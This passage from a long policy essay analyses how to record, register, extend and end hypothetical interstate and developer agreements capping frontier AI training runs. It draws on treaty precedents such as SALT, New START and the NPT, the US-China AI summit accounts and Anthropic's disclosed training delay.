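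A would probably refuse to keep the first default after the term, because B could then extend a 12-month cap indefinitely by never approving anything. Instead, B gets time to examine the run and prepare a response. Paragraph 4 covers every run above the limit, listed or not, so X cannot avoid the wait by cancelling its suspended run and announcing a slightly different one. The paragraph applies only when the term runs out, since a state that withdraws under Article 9 has already given four months' notice. A and B should add Article 10 to the articles they apply provisionally.

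Paragraph 2 allows preparation, which A and B could hardly ban. That leaves the Soviet problem partly unsolved, since A could still have everything ready by January.

X can accept a stricter default in its own safety framework, because it is deciding only about its own run:

> X has put its planned training run above 10^27 operations on hold. X will not begin the run until 1 March 2028 or until the independent safety committee of its board confirms in writing that X has passed the security and monitoring tests published with this commitment, whichever is later. If the committee makes no decision, the run stays on hold. X will announce any restart on the day it happens.

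X still appoints the committee's members and can amend its framework, so this arrangement is weaker than a regulator's veto. The published tests are the main constraint on X. It should set them in March 2027, a year before anyone knows how its models will score.

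## Recording what was agreed

By January 2028, States A and B could have exchanged a list of suspended training runs, two technical reports and a written extension of their cap. Anyone who wants to know whether developer X may start its run will need all of these documents and must be sure they are current.

### What a record has to settle

- *The authentic text.* In 1889 Italy and Ethiopia signed the Treaty of Wuchale in Italian and Amharic. The Italian text obliged Ethiopia to conduct its foreign relations through Italy, while the Amharic text only allowed it to. The dispute helped cause the war of 1895–96. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention, both language versions count equally unless the parties choose one to prevail.
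- *The signatories and their authority.* The record should give each person's name and office, and the exact legal entity. Elon Musk signed the White House accord for xAI, but a lawsuit filed 11 days earlier names the company as SpaceXAI.
- *The start and end dates.* These need a time zone. If A used Californian time and B used Beijing time, B's cap would start 16 hours before A's.
- *The version in force.* Someone who reads only the September text of the White House accord will miss the two deadlines that the companies accepted in December 2026.
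- *Where the record is.* Someone has to hold the original, and the public should be able to find a copy that neither side can quietly edit.

### Registering a treaty

Article 102 of the UN Charter requires UN members to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat "as soon as possible", and the Secretariat publishes them. A state cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice (ICJ).

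An unregistered treaty still binds its parties. Qatar applied to register the 1990 Doha minutes only in June 1991, and Bahrain objected. The ICJ held that registering an agreement late or not at all does not affect its validity.

Under the General Assembly's regulations, states can register a treaty only once it has entered into force, but in practice the Secretariat accepts treaties that states are applying provisionally. A and B could therefore register their cap from 1 March 2027, and either state can register it for both. They would also have to register later changes to the terms, such as an extension or a lower limit. The full text may take years to appear in the UN's printed series, so they should also publish it themselves.

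Registration is evidence that the registering state believed a text was a treaty, but it does not turn a non-binding text into one. In *Somalia v. Kenya*, the ICJ noted that Kenya had registered the disputed memorandum and that Somalia had not protested for almost five years. If A tries to register the descriptive version of the cap, B should object in writing immediately.

Article 102 does not cover a developer's pledge or an ordinary contract between a state and a developer.

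### The US duty to report non-binding texts

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the US government to send its international agreements to Congress. An amendment that took effect in September 2023 extended the Act to significant non-binding instruments. The State Department must now report both kinds every month and publish most of them, normally within about four months. Exceptions include classified material.

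A non-binding instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member of the Senate or House foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. The rule excludes non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so a government could avoid disclosure by having one of those agencies sign.

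The Act covers some agreements with companies, because it applies to instruments with "foreign entities, including non-state actors" as well as with foreign governments and international organisations. A non-binding arrangement between the US government and a French or Chinese developer could therefore qualify if it was significant enough. The White House accord falls outside the Act because all six companies that signed it are American. The August 2026 framework for reviewing models before release also falls outside the Act to the extent that it covers American developers, which helps explain how the administration can keep that text private.

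If State A were the United States, it would have to report the cap in either version, since even the descriptive one would probably be significant. But publication could take four months, so the public might first read the text of a six-week pause more than two months after the pause had ended.

### Two accounts of one summit

President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in late September 2026, and each government then published its own account of what they had agreed on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

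| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September | What it could matter for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | Which systems the talks cover |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed "on the establishment" of it | Whether it already exists |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | Which dates count, and when the exchange is late |
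| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | When one government should contact the other |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The passage ChinaTechNews quotes from the Chinese account does not use the term, so the governments appear to disagree about whether they agreed on a name.

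The different names cause no problem as long as Washington uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But Trump asked for a proposed federal definition by 28 November, and if the United States adopts a narrow one, its account will cover fewer incidents than China's. If an ordinary AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, that could then count as an "AI incident" under China's account but not as an "SI incident" under the American one.

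The channel is also vague in both accounts. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the governments would tell each other. Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent accessing websites in either country without authorisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

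The difference between the American wording, "by November", and the Chinese wording, "in November", matters less for a meeting than it would for a limit on training. An exchange in October would satisfy only the American wording. An exchange on 30 November would satisfy the Chinese wording, but "by November" can mean before the month begins, and the exchange would then be a month late under the American wording. If A promised to start a training cap "by November" and B promised to start one "in November", each could in good faith expect a different start date.

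It is not clear whether the exchange took place. VOA expected it around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. The summit went ahead, but neither government seems to have publicly confirmed the exchange by early December. The officials may have met privately, and neither quoted passage requires anyone to announce a meeting, so the lack of confirmation does not show that either government broke its commitment.

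### What developers have instead of a registry

No public office registers developers' promises, so a reader has to rely on several partial substitutes.

Version histories are the most useful record. Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its safety framework online with a list of changes. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders that one of its security standards had to protect against, eight days before announcing that it was applying the standard to a new model. Outsiders noticed because they could compare the two versions. Such changes are much harder to spot when a company overwrites the old page.

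California's SB 53 helps only partly, because it gives a developer 30 days to publish a change. A developer could delete a 14-day waiting period, use its new model immediately, and publish the change after the 14 days would have ended. A drafter can prevent this by stating that a change takes effect only after publication.

Public databases are good for finding a text but risky to quote from. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has a copy of the White House fact sheet on the July 2023 pledges. The copy carries a notice that it is unofficial and reformatted, and may omit footnotes and tables. AGORA also lists the document as "enacted by a private-sector company", although the White House published it and nothing was enacted. More importantly, the fact sheet only summarises the eight pledges and leaves out the "until" clause, so someone who relied on it would not know when the pledges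 end.

Archived pages preserve a text after its publisher has changed or removed it, but they don't show whether anyone still considers it valid. The 2023 pledges in the Biden White House archive are an example. Even for a current text, the most convenient copy may be hosted by someone other than the publisher. Amodei's November essay, for example, cites the White House accord through a link to a university's collection of presidential documents.

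**Securities filings** are harder to alter. A company files them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which puts them in its public database, EDGAR, with a filing date. A correction appears as a new document, and the old one remains. But a company has to disclose what matters to investors, which may not include the date a training run starts.

### Anthropic's delay in two documents

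Anthropic's postponed training run is a good test of these substitutes, because the company described the delay to investors in October 2026 and to the public in November.

Anthropic filed its Form S-1 on 26 October, and it is on EDGAR under accession number 0001628280-26-067168. A US company files this form, which contains the prospectus, before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026, blogging as thezvi) links to the filing. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full the essay's short paragraph on the delay.

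| | Prospectus, October | Essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Investors | Legislators and the public |
| Model | A new frontier base model | "Our next model" |
| Length | More than a month | At least six weeks |
| Dates | "Recently" | "From November to January" |
| Reason | Theft of model weights and intellectual property | Security of the weights, and alignment |
| Expected effect | Slower progress than competitors, possible loss of revenue | A "very substantial" delay in a close race |

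Both accounts can be true. Six weeks is more than a month, and a company may emphasise theft to investors and alignment to everyone else, which Tech Trenches calls "Same fact, two audiences". The two documents very likely describe the same delay, but this is not certain. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that the prospectus did not identify the model, say when the delay occurred or state whether it changed the launch schedule.

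News reports added some confusion. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* states that Anthropic "paused training" for more than a month, although it also reports that the filing described a delay to pretraining. Unlike a delay, a pause means the developer already has a partly trained model. Five weeks after the filing, Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) presented the delay as a revelation, understandably, since the prospectus mentioned it within about 94 pages of risk factors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) was still reporting it from the prospectus on the day the shares began trading.

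The documents also give different impressions of what Anthropic will do alone. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay and a 14-day wait as voluntary steps Anthropic was already taking on its own. The company may have changed its mind, or its lawyers may have wanted investors to expect as little as possible. Anyone relying on the essay should at least know that the prospectus was more cautious.

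Neither document gives the original start date, which Tech Trenches says nobody outside Anthropic saw, so outsiders cannot calculate the length of the delay. A move "from November to January" could take anywhere from 32 days (30 November to 1 January) to 91 days (1 November to 31 January). If training starts on 1 January, a six-week delay means Anthropic originally planned to start by 20 November. If it actually planned to start in early December, it will have waited less than six weeks.

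Earlier drafts of the S-1 may narrow down when Anthropic decided to wait. Anthropic announced that it had submitted a confidential draft, which AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) dates to 1 June. Companies must normally make such drafts public at least 15 days before they start marketing the shares, so anyone can compare the June draft and any later ones with the October filing to see when the statement about the delay first appeared. That would give the latest possible date for the decision, but not the date when training was supposed to begin.

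### What an evaluator or a dated deposit would add

An embedded evaluator with employee-like access could read the training schedule before a delay, check the computing records during it, and confirm when the run starts. Outsiders can't do any of this from published documents. The evaluator could also check the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei does not say whether anyone does this or records which jobs used the new model.

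Amodei says Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators. Tech Trenches reports that METR's researchers, who measured the company's pace, worked there from 12 August to 29 October, so they were still there when Anthropic filed its prospectus. It is not clear whether they saw the training schedule, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An evaluator can improve the public record only if it may publish at least a short statement without the company's approval. A statement such as "No pretraining of this model took place before 4 January" would be enough and would reveal few trade secrets.

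A cheaper option is a dated deposit, in which the developer writes down its plan before it decides to wait and gives it to someone who can later prove the date. Medical research has a similar system. Since 2005, many leading journals have refused to publish clinical trials that were not publicly registered before the first patient enrolled, which makes it harder for researchers to change a trial's main question after seeing the results.

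A developer may not want to publish its training schedule, but it can publish a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Developer X would do this in four steps:

1. X writes "Start 15 March 2027, 3 × 10^27 operations" and adds a long random string of characters.
2. X calculates the hash and publishes it on 1 February, while keeping the text secret.
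3. When the delay ends, X publishes the text and the random string.
4. Anyone can recalculate the hash. If it matches, X wrote that text by 1 February and has not changed it since.

The random string is essential. Without it, a rival could calculate the hash for every plausible date and size until one matched.

The deposit proves when X wrote the text, but not that X meant it. X could deposit ten plans with ten different start dates and later reveal only the one that makes its delay look longest. It could also write down a start date it knows is too early because its chips won't arrive until summer. An evaluator can deal with both problems by holding the only deposit and checking it against X's orders and staffing. This also keeps the schedule from X's rivals, which avoids adding to the antitrust risk.

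For its current delay, Anthropic can no longer make a convincing deposit of the original date, but it could still show an evaluator its internal schedules from the summer, if they exist, and let the evaluator publish the planned date.

### A checklist

| Check | Between states | For a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Which language version prevails? | Does the text have a version number and a date? |
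| Authority | Who signed, in what office, and with what power? | Which legal entity promised, and who approved it? |
| Dates | What are the first and last days, and in which time zone? | What was the original date of any delayed run? |
| Changes | Has a party registered and published each one? | Can readers compare every old version with the new one? |
| Location | Is the text registered with the UN and on both governments' sites? | Is there a copy that the company cannot alter? |
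| Announcements | Do both governments quote the same text? | Do investors and the public get the same facts? |
| Performance | Who confirms that a promised meeting took place? | Who confirms that the developer waited? |

### A record clause for States A and B

> **Article 11: Record**
> 1. The Parties sign this Agreement in English and in their own languages. If the texts differ, the English text prevails. All dates run from midnight to midnight, Coordinated Universal Time.
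> 2. Within seven days of signature, each Party shall publish the full Agreement with the name and office of each signatory. Any official summary shall link to it and use its defined terms.
> 3. State A shall apply to register this Agreement with the United Nations Secretariat by 15 March 2027. It shall apply to register any extension or other change to its terms within 14 days.
> 4. The Parties shall keep a joint public register. It shall contain, in numbered order, every decision, objection and notice under this Agreement. If a document is confidential, the register shall instead show its date, its subject and a hash of its text.
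> 5. Within seven days of each meeting required by Article 8, the Parties shall publish its date and a list of those who attended. If a meeting does not take place on time, either Party may record this in the register.

Paragraph 2 allows each government to summarize the agreement for its own public, but a reader can always check the summary against the full text. Paragraph 5 would have settled whether the November exchange between the United States and China took place. If A fails to register the agreement under paragraph 3, B can, since Article 102 lets either party register it. A and B should add Article 11 to the articles they apply provisionally, or the register will not exist during the months when they most need it.

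Developer X can add its own version to its safety framework:

> On 1 February 2027, X deposited the planned start date and size of its suspended run with its independent evaluator. The evaluator may publish those details when the run begins, and may state at any time, without X's approval, whether any part of the run has taken place. X will keep every version of this commitment online until at least 1 March 2033. No change takes effect until X has published it.

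X has to make the deposit before it writes this clause, and ideally before it decides to suspend the run. If X has already announced the delay, the evaluator should say so when it publishes the date, because by then X would have had a reason to choose an early date.

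## Expiry, extension and withdrawal

If States A and B do nothing, their cap ends at midnight on 29 February 2028. Some related duties should last longer, because B may still have a claim over a run that A allowed in January, and each state will hold confidential information about the other's developers.

### Four endings and what survives them

- *Lapse.* The term runs out, and nobody has to do anything.
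- *Renewal.* The parties extend the term before it runs out. If they agree a day late, they have made a new treaty, and each may need its legislature's approval again.
- *Replacement.* A later treaty takes over, though sometimes not in time. The START I treaty on nuclear weapons expired in December 2009 and its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011, so American and Russian inspectors had no treaty to work under for 14 months.
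- *Exit.* One party leaves early.

Unless the parties agree otherwise, Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases them from performing a treaty that has ended, but they keep any rights and obligations that its performance had already created.

A claim for an earlier breach therefore survives, but the remedy may be small. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland, killing a photographer. France later agreed with New Zealand to keep two of the agents on a Pacific military base for three years from July 1986, but it had taken both home by May 1988. In 1990 an arbitration tribunal found that France had broken the agreement. It refused to order France to send them back because the three years were over. Instead, it recommended that France pay $2 million into a friendship fund. If A lets developer X exceed the cap in the last month it applies, B could similarly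 win its case and get very little.

A duty of confidentiality is less certain to survive the end of an agreement, because keeping a secret is arguably a form of continued performance, which Article 70 ends. The parties should therefore state how long the duty lasts. The same problem arises in private contracts, where some American courts have refused to protect a trade secret that its owner shared under a confidentiality agreement that later expired.

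| | Lapse | Renewal | Replacement | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier breaches | Claims survive | Claims survive | Claims survive unless the new treaty settles them | Claims survive |
| Confidentiality | Doubtful unless the text extends it | Continues | Depends on the new treaty | Doubtful unless the text extends it |
| Data already shared | The recipient keeps it unless it agreed to delete it | The recipient keeps it | The new treaty may allow further use | The recipient keeps it unless it agreed to delete it |
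| Restraint | Voluntary | Binding | Binding at the new level | Voluntary, and less likely |

### SALT I: nine years of restraint after a five-year treaty

The Interim Agreement of 1972, from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. It also allowed the United States up to 710 submarine missile launchers and the Soviet Union up to 950, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. Under Article VIII, reproduced in the National Academies' *Interim Agreement*, the agreement would last five years unless a more complete one replaced it sooner. The term began on 3 October 1972.

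The two governments started negotiating a replacement, SALT II, that November and had not finished by the autumn of 1977. On 23 September 1977, ten days before the expiry date, the United States announced that it would keep to the limits while the talks continued if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet government made a similar announcement two days later.

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a formal extension, probably because of American law. *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 1997) describes a 1961 statute that barred the executive from acting to "obligate" the United States to limit its arms in a militarily significant way without a treaty or legislation. Congress had approved the original five years by joint resolution, and a binding extension would have needed its approval again. Seeking that approval would have been awkward, because the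 same resolution had asked the president not to accept a future treaty that set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. A statement of American intentions created no obligation, so the president could make it without Congress.

The wording mattered because a public statement can bind a state, as France had learned three years earlier in the *Nuclear Tests* cases. Oscar Schachter's *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, from the same period, accepts that mere statements of intention are plausible evidence that the parties did not mean to be bound, but warns that this test is hard to apply when governments also want others to take them seriously. Each 1977 statement was also conditional on the other side's conduct, which gave both governments an obvious ground for withdrawing.

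Neither statement had an end date, which turned out to be useful. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, tells President Carter that the talks have entered "the home stretch", but the two sides did not sign SALT II until June 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Carter and then Reagan nevertheless promised to observe its limits as long as the Soviet Union did, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Reagan abandoned the policy in May 1986, and that November the United States exceeded a SALT II limit by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles.

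The restraint lasted about nine years after the Interim Agreement expired, almost twice as long as the agreement itself. It worked partly because each side could count the other's launchers by satellite. Bunn and Rhinelander give a less encouraging example from 1991, when Presidents Bush and Gorbachev announced parallel withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons without any inspections. A US official later reported that Russia had made far less progress than the United States in dismantling these weapons and probably had about ten times as many left. Like those weapons, training runs are harder to observe than missile silos, so A and B would need to keep exchanging data if they continued the cap informally.

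Arguments about compliance can also outlast a treaty. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1979) held a hearing on SALT I compliance almost two years after the Interim Agreement expired, although "SALT I" also covered the treaty on missile defences, which was still in force.

### New START: an offer without a matching answer

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two countries extended it in February 2021, two days before it would have expired.

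According to TASS's *End of Russia-US nuclear accords*, Russia stopped American inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, but promised to observe the main numerical limits until the treaty expired. The treaty had no suspension clause, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid, but there were no inspections in the treaty's last three years.

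In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep the limits for a year after expiry (Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026) gives the Russian account). In January 2026 a White House official said that President Trump would clarify his position "on his own timeline", as CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* reports. The treaty expired on 5 February. The two governments' statements since then do not match:

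- *Russia.* On 11 February Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. By October, Moscow was still saying that Washington had not answered its proposals, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026).
- *The United States.* Trump declined Putin's formal proposal, according to the Reuters story in Newsmax's *Russia Says It Won't Breach Limits of Expired Nuclear Treaty* (2026). His administration wants a better agreement that includes China, and Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source in August who said that no dialogue was under way.

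Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those six months ended in August without a public announcement, and it isn't clear that the deal ever existed.

In October Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi (VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). According to Russian state media, the three met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but this does not commit them to any numerical limit. Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reports that a week before the meeting, Russia and its allies expressed regret that Russia's proposal to preserve the treaty's status quo had not been carried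 out. It is unclear whether Lavrov's conditional promise still stands.

In 1977 both governments made statements before the deadline, and their forces had a common standard for years. In 2026 only one government made a statement before the deadline. A and B should therefore require each other to announce their intentions before the last day, even if one announces that it plans to build larger models.

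### The Washington Naval Treaty: a long notice period

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. American and British battleship fleets could each weigh up to 525,000 tons, and Japan's up to 315,000. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons.

Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. After that it would continue until two years after any party gave notice, and a notice from one party would end it for all five. Japan, which resented its lower limit, gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the last date on which it could end the treaty at the earliest opportunity. (Finke puts the notice at the end of a 24-year period, but the minimum term was just under 15 years from signature.)

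The two-year notice period gave the other parties time to negotiate a replacement. Talks opened in London in December 1935. Japan walked out in January, but the United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty in March 1936. Countries also used the two years to prepare for the old treaty's end. Japanese designers worked on the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, and shipbuilders began building it in November 1937. Britain started building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the old treaty ended.

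For a training cap, two years' notice would be far too long, since A and B agreed on only 12 months. But they should expect the same behaviour on the first day. If a dozen states joined the cap, a clause like Article XXIII of the naval treaty would also let the least committed one end it for everyone, whereas an ordinary withdrawal clause would keep it in place for the other eleven.

### North Korea: does a paused notice keep running?

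Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has the same "extraordinary events" test for withdrawal as Article 9 of the invented agreement, but requires three months' notice. (Finke wrongly gives six months.) A withdrawing state must notify all other parties and the UN Security Council and explain the events.

North Korea gave notice of its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 March 1993. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, it "suspended" the withdrawal after talks with the United States. On 10 January 2003 it ended the suspension and announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because only one day of the notice period remained.

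The NPT does not mention suspending a notice of withdrawal. Some governments thought that North Korea had cancelled its first notice and needed to give three months' notice again. Others doubted that a state already violating its inspection duties could leave. The parties never settled the question. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council then demanded that it retract its withdrawal. Finke notes that many parties still do not recognise the withdrawal. The Council affirmed in 2009 that a state which leaves the NPT remains responsible for violations it committed as a member.

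A and B can prevent the argument about dates with one sentence stating that a cancelled notice no longer counts. They could also restrict when a state may leave. Finke describes two examples of this. The Paris climate agreement allowed no notice of withdrawal in its first three years, and the treaty banning nuclear weapons keeps a departing state bound for as long as it is fighting a war. A training cap could similarly keep a state bound while inspectors investigate a suspected breach, but its rival could then stop it from leaving by making repeated accusations.

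### Leaving when the text is silent

If a treaty has no provision on termination or withdrawal, Articles 54 and 56 of the Vienna Convention make it hard for a state to leave without the others' consent. Even a state that can show an implied right to leave must give at least 12 months' notice.

In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN Secretary-General's office replied that this would require every other party's consent, and North Korea is still listed as a party. Alliances and trade treaties are more likely to imply a right to leave. A permanent training cap with no withdrawal clause could be read as allowing withdrawal or forbidding it. A party that wanted to leave would point out that arms control treaties usually let states do so, and a party that objected would reply that the drafters must have left out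 such a familiar clause on purpose.

A state that wanted to leave a 12-month cap early could not rely on Article 56, because a stated end date is already a provision on ending the treaty. Without Article 9 of the invented agreement, A would have to persuade B to let it leave, wait until February, or rely on an exceptional ground such as a serious breach by B. Article 9 follows the Cold War model. The SALT I agreement also required a withdrawing state to describe the extraordinary events behind its decision, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I Text* shows, but its notice period was six months.

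### Would a jump in AI capability be enough?

Suppose a developer discovers a training method in June 2027 that makes a run of 10^26 operations as productive as one of 10^28 had been in March. A might argue that the cap no longer makes sense and invoke Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances. It would have to show all of the following:

1. The change is fundamental, and the parties did not foresee it.
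2. The old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent.
3. The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations they still have to perform.

The International Court of Justice has applied these conditions strictly. In 1973 Iceland argued that changes in fishing had released it from an agreement to let the court hear disputes over its fishing limits. The court replied that a change must make the remaining duties essentially different from those the state had accepted. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), Hungary tried to leave a 1977 treaty to build dams on the Danube, citing political upheaval, poorer economic prospects and new environmental knowledge. The court did not consider the new knowledge completely unforeseen and noted that the treaty provided ways to take it into account.

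Hungary's case is uncomfortably close to A's. A and B set up a Technical Group to measure algorithmic progress, so they plainly foresaw progress, though A could argue that they did not foresee a hundredfold jump in three months. The third condition is harder for A to meet, because its duty to stop runs above 10^27 operations is the same in June as it was in March. The discovery makes the cap less effective and may make A keener to leave, but it does not essentially change that duty.

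Finke's example of an outside state catching up has the same difficulty, because that could destroy A's reason for signing without changing what A has to do. A would have a somewhat better argument if it had also promised to inspect every cluster capable of dangerous training, and the new method suddenly made thousands of small clusters dangerous, because its inspection duty would then have grown enormously.

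Article 62 is also slow. A state that invokes it must normally notify the others and wait at least three months for objections, and B would certainly object. A drafter worried about a sudden jump should name it in the text, for example as a reason for an emergency meeting within 14 days. Naming the jump makes Article 62 even harder to use, because it shows that the parties foresaw the event, but an emergency meeting is worth more than a legal argument that has almost never succeeded.

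### Why developers' pledges expire silently

When a treaty is about to end, at least one other government usually has a reason to ask what happens next, but a developer that made a public pledge has no counterparty to notify. No general law requires the developer to announce that the pledge's end date has passed. Similarly, nobody in government seems responsible for saying whether the 2023 White House commitments still apply. After each new model, Anthropic's 14-day wait ends without any outsider needing to know the date.

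Expiry also leaves less evidence than a change of policy, because the text stays the same when a date passes. When Anthropic revised its safety framework to drop a promise to pause, readers could compare the old version with the new one.

California's SB 53 has the same gap, because it requires a developer to publish changes to its framework, and the expiry of a time-limited pledge is not a change. X could leave the sentence about its cap online and start a larger run on 1 March 2028, and a casual reader would assume the cap still applied.

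### What the law can still reach

There are three distinct situations. In the first, X secretly breaks its pledge on 20 February 2028, nine days before the pledge ends. In the second, X keeps the pledge and starts a larger run in March without an announcement. In the third, X does the same but still tells customers in April that it "limits every training run to 10^27 operations".

| Legal route | Breach in February | Silent start in March | False claim in April |
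|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Yes, if X promised a counterparty | Only if the contract requires notice | Possibly |
| FTC Act | Possibly, if X's claims misled customers | Unlikely | Yes, if the claim matters to customers |
| Securities law | Yes, if X knowingly misled investors and they lost money | Usually not | Yes, on the same conditions |
| SB 53 | Yes, if the pledge was in X's framework | No | Yes, if the claim concerns catastrophic risk |
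| Binding commitment under the EU AI Act | Yes | Only if the commitment continues | Possibly |

A complainant must also act in time. California generally allows four years to sue over a written contract. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 have two years from discovering the facts and no more than five from the violation. The deadline for an SB 53 penalty may be only one year, because California has a short general limit for penalties owed to the state. An outsider who learns in the summer of 2029 about X's February run could therefore be too late for the most suitable route.

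X can usually let its pledge lapse without telling investors. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main part of Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, but they can sue if the omission makes something else the company said misleading. X would therefore probably have to disclose the lapse if it told investors that its "commitments on training remain central to how we manage risk".

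The antitrust risk also outlasts the pledge. If X and Y agreed on the cap unlawfully, customers generally have four years to claim damages, even if both developers have since stopped following it.

### Expiry and survival clauses

The invented agreement needs one new paragraph in Article 9 and one new article:

Under Article 9(4), a Party may cancel its notice of withdrawal before the withdrawal takes effect, and any later notice starts a new four-month period. Article 12 requires each Party to state publicly, at least 30 days before the term in Article 7 runs out, whether it intends to keep to the limit afterwards and until what date. This statement is not legally binding. The rest of Article 12 applies once the Agreement ends for any reason, or once its provisional application ends without entry into force. Each Party remains responsible for its earlier breaches, and if one notifies the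 other of a claim within two years, either may take the claim to arbitration under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration. If a developer carried out a Training Run in breach of the limit, the Party with jurisdiction over that developer must ensure that nobody uses, releases or further trains the resulting model until 12 months after the end date. Each Party must keep the other's confidential information secret for ten years and use it only to check compliance or pursue a claim. It must delete its copies after two years or once any claim under Article 12(3) is over, whichever is later. Within seven days, the Parties must also record the date and cause of the ending in the joint register, which they must keep online for ten years. If another treaty has replaced the Agreement, Article 7(4) no longer applies.

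Paragraph 1 draws on SALT I. It will matter most if B's legislature has still not approved the agreement by February 2028, because Article 7 allows an extension only after entry into force. In that case, matching statements would be the quickest way to keep the cap in place. A could refuse to continue the cap, but B would have a month's warning.

Paragraph 4 addresses the *Rainbow Warrior* problem. Nobody can undo a prohibited run after the term, but A can stop X from profiting from it for a year. A's domestic statute must therefore last longer than the cap, because if both expire on the same day, A will owe B a duty it has no power to perform.

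A and B should add Article 12 to the list of articles that apply provisionally, and state in Article 6 that the end of provisional application does not affect Article 12. A survival clause like this can bind a party after provisional application ends, as Russia found under the Energy Charter Treaty.

Developer X should add an ending to its pledge as well:

> By 1 February 2028, X will publish whether it intends to keep any limit on its training runs after this commitment ends. Within seven days of the commitment ending for any reason, X will mark it as ended wherever it appears and publish the size of the largest run X carried out during the term. X will keep its training records until 1 March 2033 and let its independent evaluator examine them. X will not use or release a model trained in breach of this commitment before 1 March 2029.

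If X puts these duties in its safety framework, California's attorney general could still seek a penalty from X in March 2028 for not marking the pledge as ended, even though the limit itself no longer applied. X could delete the duties too, but it would have to publish and justify the change, so the pledge could no longer disappear unnoticed.

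## When the meaning changes later

The agreement limits any "Training Run that uses more than 10^27 Operations in total", but the negotiators never discussed how the training data would be produced. Suppose developer X uses 5 × 10^26 operations to generate training data with an older model, then trains a new model on it in June 2027 with another 9 × 10^26. State A counts only the operations used to train the new model and sees no breach of the cap. State B adds the two figures, gets 1.4 × 10^27 and protests.

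One party to an agreement cannot change its wording without the other's consent, so it has to argue about what the existing words mean. An organization that wrote its own pledge can usually just edit it.

### How states reread a treaty

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention tells a reader to interpret a treaty in good faith, using three things together:

- *The ordinary meaning of the words.* Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, and writing the data adjusts nothing, which helps A.
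- *Their context.* This includes the preamble, the annexes and the other articles. If the definition of "Training Run" counts fine-tuning and adds successive runs together, the parties apparently wanted to capture all the computing that goes into a model. That helps B.
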